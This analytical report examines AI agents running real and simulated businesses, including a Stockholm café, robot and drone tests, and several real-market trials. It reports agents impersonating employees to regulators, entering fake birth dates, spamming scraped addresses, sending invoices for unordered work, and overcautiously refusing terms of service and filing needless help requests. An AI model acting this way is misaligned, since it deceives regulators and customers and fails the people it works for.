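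Simulated people also differ from employees in that they answer messages promptly, have no other job, and exist only for the length of the task. A simulated colleague can be told to be rude or late, but it won't take a job elsewhere because of how the agent spoke to it months earlier, or start coming in late because a co-worker got away with it. The models that play these parts are also trained to be helpful, which probably makes them easier to manage than most people.

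Some of the work of managing staff could be tested in a long simulation such as Vending-Bench. A designer could add two assistants with hidden reasons for their behaviour, have one start arriving late in the second month, and reveal this to the agent only through the daily opening times. The score could include how many weeks the agent takes to act and whether it treats an assistant with a sick child differently. This would test whether the agent notices such problems, which Luna failed to do. The realism of the assistants' reactions, such as quitting, forgiving or complaining, would still depend on the model playing them, and checking it would require records from shops with human staff.

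## Handling goods, premises and equipment

Much of the work an agent needs staff for is physical. It involves both planning and acting, which are easy to confuse. Planning means deciding what should be where and when, such as how much bread to order, when the locksmith should come, or which permit the pavement tables need. Acting means carrying, stocking, cooking and repairing things. An agent without a body can plan by email, but it needs people to do the physical tasks.

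Planning still depends on people in the building. An agent usually relies on a barista to check the fridge and report how much milk is left, and if that count is wrong, a plan based on it fails even if the reasoning was good.

### Mona's café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Mona handled the paperwork well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Mona turned the lease into a prioritised list of tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that Mona set up electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and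 opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It was sometimes dishonest, and impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities.

Setting up a business consists largely of one-off jobs that end with a document, so it is fairly similar to the tasks in a horizon suite. Ordering stock is different because it never ends, and Mona was much worse at it. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and fell back on expensive emergency orders from a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona hadn't considered that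 the driver for a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery, perhaps the same one, had no key or door code.

Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. It ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' explanation for the canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told AFP that "ordering isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

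Mona correctly noticed that fresh tomatoes spoil and canned ones don't, but missed that canned tomatoes are unsuitable for sandwiches, which anyone who has made a sandwich would know. Neither this mistake nor the one with the eggs was a failure of memory.

### How a forgotten order becomes waste

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona made other purchases because it had forgotten earlier orders. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Petersson told the Associated Press that when the record of an order drops out of that window, Mona completely forgets having placed it.

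A shop that keeps a product in stock can work out each order with a simple sum:

$$\text{order} = \text{target} - (\text{stock on the shelf} + \text{stock on its way})$$

Anyone in the café can count the stock on the shelf, but until a delivery arrives, the stock on order exists only in somebody's records or memory. An agent that forgets an order counts it as zero and orders the full amount again. In April, Mona reviewed its tasks about every 30 minutes, according to Business Today (2026), so it would have nearly a hundred chances to repeat an order that took two days to arrive. Mona once placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Forgetting the earlier orders would produce this pattern, though Mona may simply have thought of ten things separately.

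Whether a duplicate order becomes waste depends on the product. If two baristas each use five pairs of gloves a day, 3,000 gloves last 150 days, and the main drawback is that they tie up cash and shelf space. Surplus bread has to be thrown away the next morning.

Suppose a café buys cinnamon buns for $1 each, sells them for $4, and throws away whatever is left at closing time. Customers want 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 buns a day, each with a 20% chance. An extra bun is worth ordering if its chance of selling is more than its cost divided by its price, here 25%. The best order is 14 buns, because the 13th and 14th sell on the 40% of days when customers want at least 14, while the 15th and 16th sell on only 20% of days.

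| Buns ordered | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average profit per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (missed deadline) | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | $28.40 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 | $31.20 |
| 14 | 11.6 | 2.4 | $32.40 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | $32.00 |
| 28 (order placed twice) | 12 | 16 | $20.00 |

The best order is 14 buns, two more than the average demand, so even a well-run café should expect to throw some away. Small errors in forecasting demand hardly matter, because ordering 12 or 16 costs at most $1.20 a day. Placing the order twice costs $12.40, and missing the deadline costs $32.40. If a grocery service charges $2.50 a bun plus $10 for delivery, the café can expect to recover at most $3.40 of that with an emergency order. One missed order and one double order in a six-day week would cut the profit on buns by 23%. An agent that forecasts badly but keeps a reliable list of its orders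 would therefore do better than one that forecasts very well but forgets them, and ordinary software can keep such a list.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo than mistakes in code, where a programmer can restore an earlier version or try a change on a copy first. To send back tomatoes, the café needs a supplier who will accept them, a van and someone to carry the boxes. It can't return stale buns or repeat a day's trading with a better order. It also learns of an ordering mistake only when the shelf is empty or the bin is full, and by then it may have placed the next order. The difference is a matter of degree, since a program can delete data that nobody had copied, and a supplier may take back a sealed box of gloves.

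### The café's money, and a change of model

In May 2026 the Associated Press reported that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Landymore blames needless supplies, but the Associated Press says much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Gloves, eggs and tomatoes are very unlikely to account for a $16,000 fall. If the $13,000 deposit came out of Mona's budget, it would explain most of it. A tenant normally gets a deposit back.

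When Nextgov/FCW's columnist visited in June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of 300,000 (about $28,000), though the two reports disagree about the starting sum. The café had lost another 715 kronor that morning. At that daily rate, the money would have lasted less than four weeks. The café was still open in November, so either Andon Labs put in more money or the losses shrank.

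Andon Labs had by then moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak found the new version far more attentive to stock, checking quantities down to the box and asking why a table hadn't bought cinnamon buns. Yet on the day of the visit most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which Mona hadn't ordered. A shortage of cash may have contributed. When Grzelczak asked for a sandwich fridge, Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. Mona still needed someone on site to tell it what was happening to the food, and agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance only after Grzelczak pointed out that they went bad before anyone bought them.

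In the latest report, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) wrote on 12 November that most days brought fewer than 10 purchases. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue. An agent that reviews its tasks every half-hour runs up those fees whether or not anyone comes in. The café had taken 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, or about 3,100 a day, whereas ten purchases of 100 kronor each would bring in 1,000. Better ordering could not make a café with a barista and a lease profitable on that, so the accounts are weak evidence about Mona's planning, and the supplier deadlines and the empty counter are better evidence.

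### Passing the butter

A robot could in principle take over some of the baristas' work, and Andon Labs has tested whether general AI models can control one. In many advanced robots, a language model decides what to do next, such as going to the kitchen, and a second model turns that decision into movements of joints and grippers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the language model. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so people had to load and unload the butter. The model could drive and turn the robot, send it to a point on a map, take photographs and exchange messages with people in the office.

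Each model tried six tasks, five times each. For comparison, three people operated the same robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the packages by the entrance | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
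| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specifically for robots scored only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for route planning to luck, because models kept aiming straight through walls until the robot happened to drift around the corner.

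The two lowest scores had little to do with steering. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charging station six seconds later. This resembles the failures to follow up in the previous section, and a sentence in the instructions might prevent it. In one of the more physical failures, a model that tried to warn people about some stairs drove closer to photograph them, misjudged the distance and went over the edge.

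These scores are from October 2025 and are based on 30 runs per model, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also don't cover grasping, which is needed to unpack a box of dishes.

### Flying a drone and fetching a ball

Andon Labs' newer test, Drone-Bench, shows faster progress. The models don't choose each movement. They write programs that fly a drone through an office to find a particular person and follow them. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes the five parts of the job:

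- turning videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles
- working out where the drone is on that map
- planning a path between rooms and flying it
- finding the person in the video feed from a photograph of their face
- keeping the person in view at a steady distance

Most of the testing takes place in simulation. To pass a part, a model has to match programs that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of AI coding agents. The staff were AI experts, not full-time roboticists, so the standard is realistic but not especially high.

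Andon Labs tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models generally got further on every part. Fable 5 did best. Its best results from ten attempts beat the human-and-AI standard on every part except building the 3D model, where it reached about 47% of the standard. On average it met the standard on three of the five parts. Anthropic estimates that models take about six months to go from doing something once to doing it reliably.

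Andon Labs then let Fable 5's programs fly a real drone. The drone followed a person more closely than it did with the reference programs. But errors in the 3D model carried over into the map and the route, and the drone flew into a wall that the programs had mistaken for a doorway. Because the parts depend on one another, the drone can fail even when four of the five work well. Anthropic draws the hopeful conclusion that a model may suddenly be able to do the whole job once it can reconstruct the room.

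Tests with a robot dog showed the same split between programming a machine and controlling it. In August 2025 two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, one of which could use Claude, had to connect to the dog's sensors, write software to control it, and get it to retrieve a beach ball. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The four tasks that both human teams had finished took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181, and Opus 4.7 under ten. Opus 4.7 could also move the dog behind the ball, but it controlled the dog poorly when it tried to knock the ball back, and it failed. The employees had also failed to program that step, but with a hand-held controller and some practice they could nudge the ball back, because they saw at once when it rolled off course and corrected the next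 push.

General models have become good at the parts of robotics that they can turn into software. They are weaker at tasks that require an accurate sense of a space or constant small corrections, and stockroom work involves both. Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5, so the gap may already be narrower than it was in these tests.

### What robots can do in a shop

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots, including special-purpose machines that no language model controls, can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, but mostly in limited settings. A Korean news report on the study, 최's *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026), explains that the study distinguished places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly places such as warehouses and unpredictable ones such as roads. Stanford HAI's *AI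 Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, though self-driving vehicles are a notable exception.

A small shop isn't built for robots, and its work varies. Robots can do 97% of the tasks in packing, which is among the jobs they do best. General repair is among the jobs they do worst. Present robots can do little of it even in highly controlled conditions, so fixing the kitchenware shop's sticking lock will need a locksmith for some time.

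Cost is a bigger obstacle than ability for many other tasks. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot can weld, for example, but automating the work around it, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks. By then, a robot would cost about 30% of today's price.

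That forecast relies heavily on past trends. Anthropic finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before, and at that pace the remaining quarter would take about 34 years to halve. Most of that period came before models could program a robot dog in ten minutes. Cheaper programming should help most where the machine is already affordable and setup is the main expense, but it won't by itself make motors or grippers cheaper.

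### Two minutes of coffee-making

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The best model of the time had a horizon of about five hours on METR's own tasks. The coffee figure is a rough estimate for one chore and one model, which Kwa used to show how much horizons differ between kinds of work. They also differ for using a computer by sight.

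The number has a fairly clear meaning within a single chore. Suppose making coffee consists of ten-second steps, and one failed step ruins the cup. A two-minute horizon means a 50% chance of getting through 12 steps in a row, which requires a success rate of about 94.4% per step. A one-hour horizon means 360 steps and requires about 99.8%, so the robot would have to make about 30 times fewer errors per step. If it could notice its mistakes and try again, it could manage with a lower success rate, so recovering from a missed grip may matter as much as avoiding one. Some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone.

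Comparing different chores by how long they take people makes much less sense. The time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. In physical work the opposite is common, which is known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People pick up an egg or step around a chair without thinking, but both have been very difficult for machines. In Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 finished in minutes the programming that had taken people hours, but it failed to nudge a ball, which people could do after a little practice.

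Physical tasks also take time for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Painting a wall may take three hours because the wall is large, and a pot of coffee may take four minutes because the water has to drip through. If success doesn't depend on length, METR's formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon. A robot that succeeded at 70% of tasks of every length would get an almost infinite horizon, and one that succeeded at 30% would get a horizon close to zero.

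A café owner would learn more from a record of how often somebody has to step in during an ordinary day and what each intervention costs. The record would have to come from her own premises, since a robot that can navigate a tidy warehouse may fail in a narrow kitchen with a wet floor. It should include planning failures, such as when a barista has to get up before five to open a locked door, as well as physical ones, such as when a barista has to pick up something a robot dropped.

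## Finding customers and adapting to a changing market

Mona's café in Stockholm needed more customers as well as better stock orders. Someone had to work out what people nearby would pay for, tell them about the café, and rethink the plan if a rival opened across the street or the price of coffee beans rose.

People who write test tasks choose the product and the buyer in advance. For example, they decide that a faster share-trading program is worth having, and the scoring program accepts any version that is fast enough. In business, an agent can build exactly what it planned and find that nobody wants it. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) note in *Business Arena* that even the longest coding tests have a correct answer, and that nothing changes while the agent is working.

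The owner of the kitchenware shop also has a goal, to make a profit. But when her rival cuts the price of knives, knowing that goal isn't enough for her to decide how to respond. Her later sales will be slow and unreliable evidence of whether she chose well.

### How long it takes to judge a price change

Suppose she sells an average of six knives a week at $50 and pays $30 for each, which earns her $120 a week. At $45 she would have to sell eight a week to earn the same. She cuts the price, and in the first week she sells eight.

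She can learn very little from that. Customers turn up at random, so even if the new price made no difference, she would sell eight or more in about one week out of four. If the cut had raised her average to eight, she would still sell six or fewer in nearly a third of weeks.

If she sells an average of $a$ knives a week at the old price and $b$ at the new one, the number of weeks she needs at each price is roughly

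$$\text{weeks} = \frac{7.85\,(a+b)}{(a-b)^2}$$

The formula assumes that customers arrive independently of one another. The 7.85 comes from two statistical conventions, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Average weekly sales, old price and new | Time needed at each price | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 7 | 102 weeks | 4 years |
| 6 and 8 | 27 weeks | 13 months |
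| 6 and 12 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 60 and 80 | 3 weeks | 5 or 6 weeks |
| 600 and 800 | 2 days | 4 days |

She needs more than a year to be confident that sales have risen from six to eight. By then Christmas has passed, and the rival has probably changed his price again. The drinks kiosk sells about 770 cans a week, close to the last row, so whoever runs it can detect a change in sales within days.

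Selling online doesn't remove the wait. According to Analytics Toolkit's *A/B Testing with a Small Sample Size*, a website typically needs between 50,000 and 500,000 users to detect an improvement of 5 to 10%. A web shop with 100 visitors a day would need 16 months to almost 14 years to get that many. The shop can at least show the old and new pages to different visitors during the same weeks, so Christmas affects both equally.

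Feedback is often late as well as noisy. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulation of running a supermarket, pricing and stocking decisions can take several days to show results. A shop that orders its Christmas stock in September waits three months to find out how well it sells.

A sensible business owner acts without waiting for statistical proof. Before changing a price, she can ask customers, check a competitor's prices and recall what happened after earlier price cuts. She will sometimes be wrong, but a price is easy to change back. Much of the skill lies in making reasonable use of weak evidence. An agent that reacted to every week's sales figures would keep changing the price for no reason.

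### Calendar time and labour time

Time horizons measure tasks by the labour they require. Changing the price of the knives takes a minute and checking the sales perhaps five minutes a week, so the 13-month experiment involves less than five hours of work. METR's method would class it as a half-day task, well within the reach of current agents. An agent that worked ten times as fast as the owner would save about four hours of work, but the experiment would still take 13 months.

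*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) measures the difference between working time and calendar time. People with e-commerce experience ran a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 simulated days. The median shift took 5.1 hours, including breaks. Because the simulation skips the waiting, an agent can try a price, see the result and correct it many times in an afternoon. In a real shop, the agent would finish the five hours of work sooner than a person but would still have to wait 30 to 45 days for the results.

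This makes real businesses awkward to use as tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months, by the end of a 13-month trial the newest models will have horizons about twelve times as long as that of the model being tested. Most real-market trials of newer models have lasted between one and four days, but some agents have had more time to improve. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, though people had also improved its tools during that time.

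### Make Me a Million-Bench

On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published the results of one such trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had to come up with the ideas, build the websites and sell to real customers. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also start helper agents.

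The rules banned contacting strangers who hadn't asked to hear from the business. The businesses had to offer easy refunds, deliver orders within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

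In the table, spending is revenue plus loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

Astra spent $65 per business on advertising. Faisal gives no advertising figures for the other two but blames heavy advertising for Fable's losses. All 12 sales came through Google Ads.

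Fable's ideas suited the 24-hour rule. It sold energy-code reports to builders who needed permits ($316 from four sales) and funeral programmes printed at short notice ($338 from two). People who need a funeral programme quickly have little time to compare sellers. The funeral business still lost $503, more than any of the other fourteen businesses, so it must have spent about $840 to win two customers.

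Astra came first because Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and Astra spent so little that it lost the least. It took in nothing, while Fable took in 41 cents for every dollar it spent and Neon took in 9 cents. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." A business that did nothing would have beaten all fifteen.

An owner should stop advertising if each dollar spent brings in 41 cents, but Astra had little basis for its forecast. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) relays Andon Labs' view that Astra's decision was based more on pessimism than on data. A three-day contest also rewards pessimism, because it ends before an agent can profit from what it learns from its first advertisements.

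Astra's own decisions also held it back. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a test that allowed none. It read the delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. Bad luck may also have contributed, since at Fable's rate of one sale for every $156 spent, Astra's $325 of advertising would have brought in only about two sales.

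Neon was the most independent of the three, but it promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

### How much 77 hours can show

Most new businesses run by people would also show a loss after 77 hours, because they pay for a website, advertisements and perhaps some stock before they have any regular customers. A fair comparison would be with people given the same $1,000, rules and three days, but neither Faisal nor 新智元 mentions one.

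Faisal's account compares Fable with human-run businesses on only one measure, the share of people who buy after clicking on an advertisement. Fable's share was 1.7%, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable made 11 sales, which at 1.7% implies about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales and, at Fable's average of $63 a sale, about $1,640 in revenue. Fable spent about $1,710, so it would have fallen about $14 per business short of breaking even, ignoring the cost of fulfilling the extra orders.

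Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 11 sales and 26. But the 4% probably comes mostly from established businesses, which have customer reviews and have had months to drop advertisements that didn't work. Fable's shops were three days old, so its 1.7% might be poor or might be what any unknown website gets in its first week.

The ranking is also fragile. One business accounts for half of Fable's losses, and without it Fable's average loss would have been $128, not far from Astra's $89. Many of the ideas depended on Christmas, so a trial in February might have gone quite differently. Faisal reports Andon Labs' conclusion that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The trial is too short to establish that they can't, but Fable's 11 sales to strangers are decent evidence that they're getting close.

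The ban on cold outreach made the agents' job harder, since founders often find their first customers by contacting them directly. There is less reason to think that lifting the ban would have made the agents succeed, because another company had already tried allowing cold outreach without success.

### An app for a day and seven start-ups for three

The AI company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol $350, a Mac and an existing iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* is the company's own account of that single trial.

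The agent handled the software well. It reviewed the app's cash, users and subscriptions, made several sound changes to the code, and decided its time was better spent finding customers than engineering. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Browser problems and bot checks kept it from using Reddit and Product Hunt, sign-in errors kept it from buying advertisements on Apple's and Meta's platforms, and its virtual bank card didn't work because of a fault at the bank. It did get permission from the founder of a patients' support group to promote the app on the group's forum. When a bot check stopped it from posting, it asked him to post for it, and he agreed.

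As the deadline approached, the agent's decisions got worse. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. With 61 users and about two hours at each price, it could not have learned anything from the changes. It also paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app and encouraged them to buy it, which amounts to paying for its own sales.

The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, although the bank balance fell by only $99.50. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model. The six price changes are better evidence of poor judgement than the lack of revenue, because an app that small can easily go a day without earning anything under any manager.

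In a follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and 72 hours to start a new business. Cold outreach wasn't banned this time, and the agents sent 2,797 emails. Grok 4.5 took job seekers' addresses from a public forum and offered to rewrite their résumés, and one of them then started a thread to ask who else was getting the spam. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

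The agents' efforts brought in 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Even a shop that converted 4% of its visitors would have about a 64% chance of selling nothing to 11 people, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the products were any good. The agents failed earlier, at getting people to look. Almost all of them also chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. The models cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times the $360 that the businesses spent.

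### Changing markets in simulation

Simulations can show how agents respond to changing conditions, because the designer decides what changes and when. In StoreBench, suppliers fail, demand falls and rivals appear. The agent may get a warning, hear only a vague rumour, or have to find out from its own sales. The score depends mostly on how much the shop's assets grow, with smaller parts for prompt delivery, refunds and attendance. Raghuvanshi and colleagues scaled the scores separately for each scenario by running simple programs through it, so a harder scenario doesn't automatically produce lower scores.

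| What happened to the shop | Best of seven models | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary trading | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The biggest supplier failed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| A trade war hit many suppliers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Demand shifted slowly with the season | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Demand crashed without warning | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| A new rival appeared | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Several shocks came at once | 0.74 | 0.75 |

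The best model also beat the people in the four scenarios that the table leaves out, such as a faulty batch of clothes and a sales festival. The people's clearest leads came when demand changed, either slowly or without warning, roughly as one would expect if experience helps people read weak signals. But there are only three human results per scenario, and they vary so much that even the 0.11 gap in the demand crash could be chance. Three of the 33 human results also replaced earlier attempts, two of them after coaching. Counting only first completed attempts lowers the human average from 0.71 to 0.66, below the best model's 0.70.

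A simple program that followed fixed rules of thumb averaged 0.76, ahead of both. The models' most common failures were rather basic. In 26% of runs they restocked too little or too late, and in one run the model let the shop's stock fall from 1,603 items to none without placing an order.

Running the shop for a long time was not an obstacle in itself. Over a simulated year without planned shocks, four of the seven models scored about 0.97. They used different supporting software for that test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. In one of its nine year-long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the shop complete on day 185 and stopped, although running a shop, unlike a coding task, has no end point.

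StoreBench has no advertising, and the shop starts with most of its product range in place. Business Arena, built by a team at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, tests more of the work of finding a market. The agent gets $80,000, decides which products to import and which countries to sell them in, and advertises them while tariffs, costs and competitors change. Pan and colleagues tested 15 models from 2026 or slightly earlier, and 51% of the runs lost money. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with an average of $188,488. A strategy that human experts wrote as a program reached $436,195 using only information available to the agents. But the experts worked for the team that built the market, so an outsider might not have done as well.

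Pan and colleagues also measured the value of particular skills by changing one part of a scripted strategy at a time. In the market they tested, choosing products at the start based on evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two careless methods. Checking the evidence for market events, such as a coming surge in demand, mattered far less, earning $6,600 more than believing every rumour.

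Some models adapted well. When a tariff rose, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, stopped selling to the United States, and then reopened that route on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. The order that followed contributed $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 reopened the same route without checking the tariff and lost $34 on its order.

The best results come from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which another Alibaba team had 18 models run online stores through a simulated year of promotions, natural disasters and supply problems. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million, which suggests that agents can cope with a changing market. There was less evidence that the models learned from experience. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear tendency to get a lower price as the year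 went on.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned nothing from a real iPhone app. The app had only a day, compared with a year for the simulated stores, but the stores also sat in a marketplace where customers were already shopping. Vending-Bench supplies customers too, because people walk past the simulated vending machine whatever the agent does. Andon Labs ranked GPT-6 Astra first on that test a few months before its successor failed to sell anything in the real market. A new website has no passers-by, and many of the places where its owner might find some use software to keep bots out. Agents therefore have trouble finding customers partly because they lack access, and platforms could reduce this problem by letting identified agents post and advertise.

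## Whether these abilities improve at the same rate as software skill

Platforms could help agents find customers by changing a few rules, but agents will get better at bargaining, spotting cheats or managing staff mostly through better models. The longest record of how fast models improve comes from software. If these other abilities improve at the same rate, a shop owner can apply METR's trend to her own business with a fixed correction. If they don't, the correction keeps changing or no sensible correction exists.

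### Three hypotheses

An ability may have the same doubling time as software skill and simply start lower. The offset, $k$, is the factor by which its horizon lies below the software horizon at the same date. If both horizons double every $d$ months, the weaker ability trails software by

$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2 k$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 64-fold offset is six doublings, or a lag of about 22 months. The bargaining horizon, for example, would always equal what the software horizon was 22 months earlier. With the seven-month doubling time that METR first estimated, the same offset would mean a lag of three and a half years.

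Alternatively, the weaker ability may double more slowly. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 64 hours for software and one hour for bargaining, and software doubles every 3.6 months. If bargaining doubles only every 7.2 months, the gap itself doubles every 7.2 months. These are made-up starting values, chosen to keep the sums simple:

| Months from the start | Software horizon | Bargaining at the same rate | Bargaining at half the rate | Gap at half the rate |
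| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 64-fold |
| 7.2 | 256 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 128-fold |
| 14.4 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours | 256-fold |
| 21.6 | 4,096 hours | 64 hours | 8 hours | 512-fold |

If bargaining improves at half the rate of software skill, its lag grows by half a month every month, from 22 months at the start to 32 in the last row. Bargaining still improves a great deal. An owner whose longest negotiation takes a day would soon have an agent that could succeed at it half the time, but if she had relied on the software trend, she would have expected that agent much too early.

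Success at bargaining may also hardly depend on how long the task takes a person, in which case bargaining has no meaningful horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds in 45% of one-hour negotiations and its successor in 55%. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for software, the horizon rises from 48 minutes to 76. With a slope of 0.1, which is nearly flat, the same improvement raises it from 15 minutes to four hours. An agent can still get better at such work, but its progress has to be measured in other ways, such as its share of the surplus against a fixed opponent or the share of scams that fool it.

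Different demands may also fit different hypotheses, so there may be no single offset for "business".

### The case for a shared trend

An agent uses one general model to debug a website, write to suppliers and plan the rota, so better reading, planning and memory should help with all three. Some recent gains have been broad. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from barely finishing the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty in half a year. The game requires long stretches of play and clicking on the right part of the screen, which is very different from writing code. The models had probably read a lot about it, but they also did reasonably well at a sequel released this year.

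Agents that guide phone customers improved just as quickly, and Project Vend's shop began to make money, although people had also improved its tools. But a model that is better overall isn't always better at a particular kind of business work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that these two models top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned less there than the older Opus 5. Broad improvement is a good reason to expect agents to get better at business, but it doesn't imply the same doubling time.

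METR has more direct evidence from other domains, where it found exponential trends similar to the one in software but at different levels. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that horizons for maths are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. With a 3.6-month doubling time, computer use by sight is 19 to 24 months behind software.

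These domains were still scored tests, and none had an opponent or an employee. The choice of tests may also make the trends look more alike than they are. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. An ability that nobody expects to improve soon is therefore less likely to get a benchmark and appear on a chart of trends.

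AI can improve steadily at tasks that involve an opponent, as it did in chess. Soon after METR's 2025 paper, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relayed a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who had applied a similar analysis to chess. He found that programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time, but chess programs clearly did improve against human opponents. A supplier is harder to deal with than a chess opponent in that he can hide information and lie, and no rule settles who won. The chess programs' abilities were also extremely uneven, since they couldn't do even simple business tasks such as ordering supplies.

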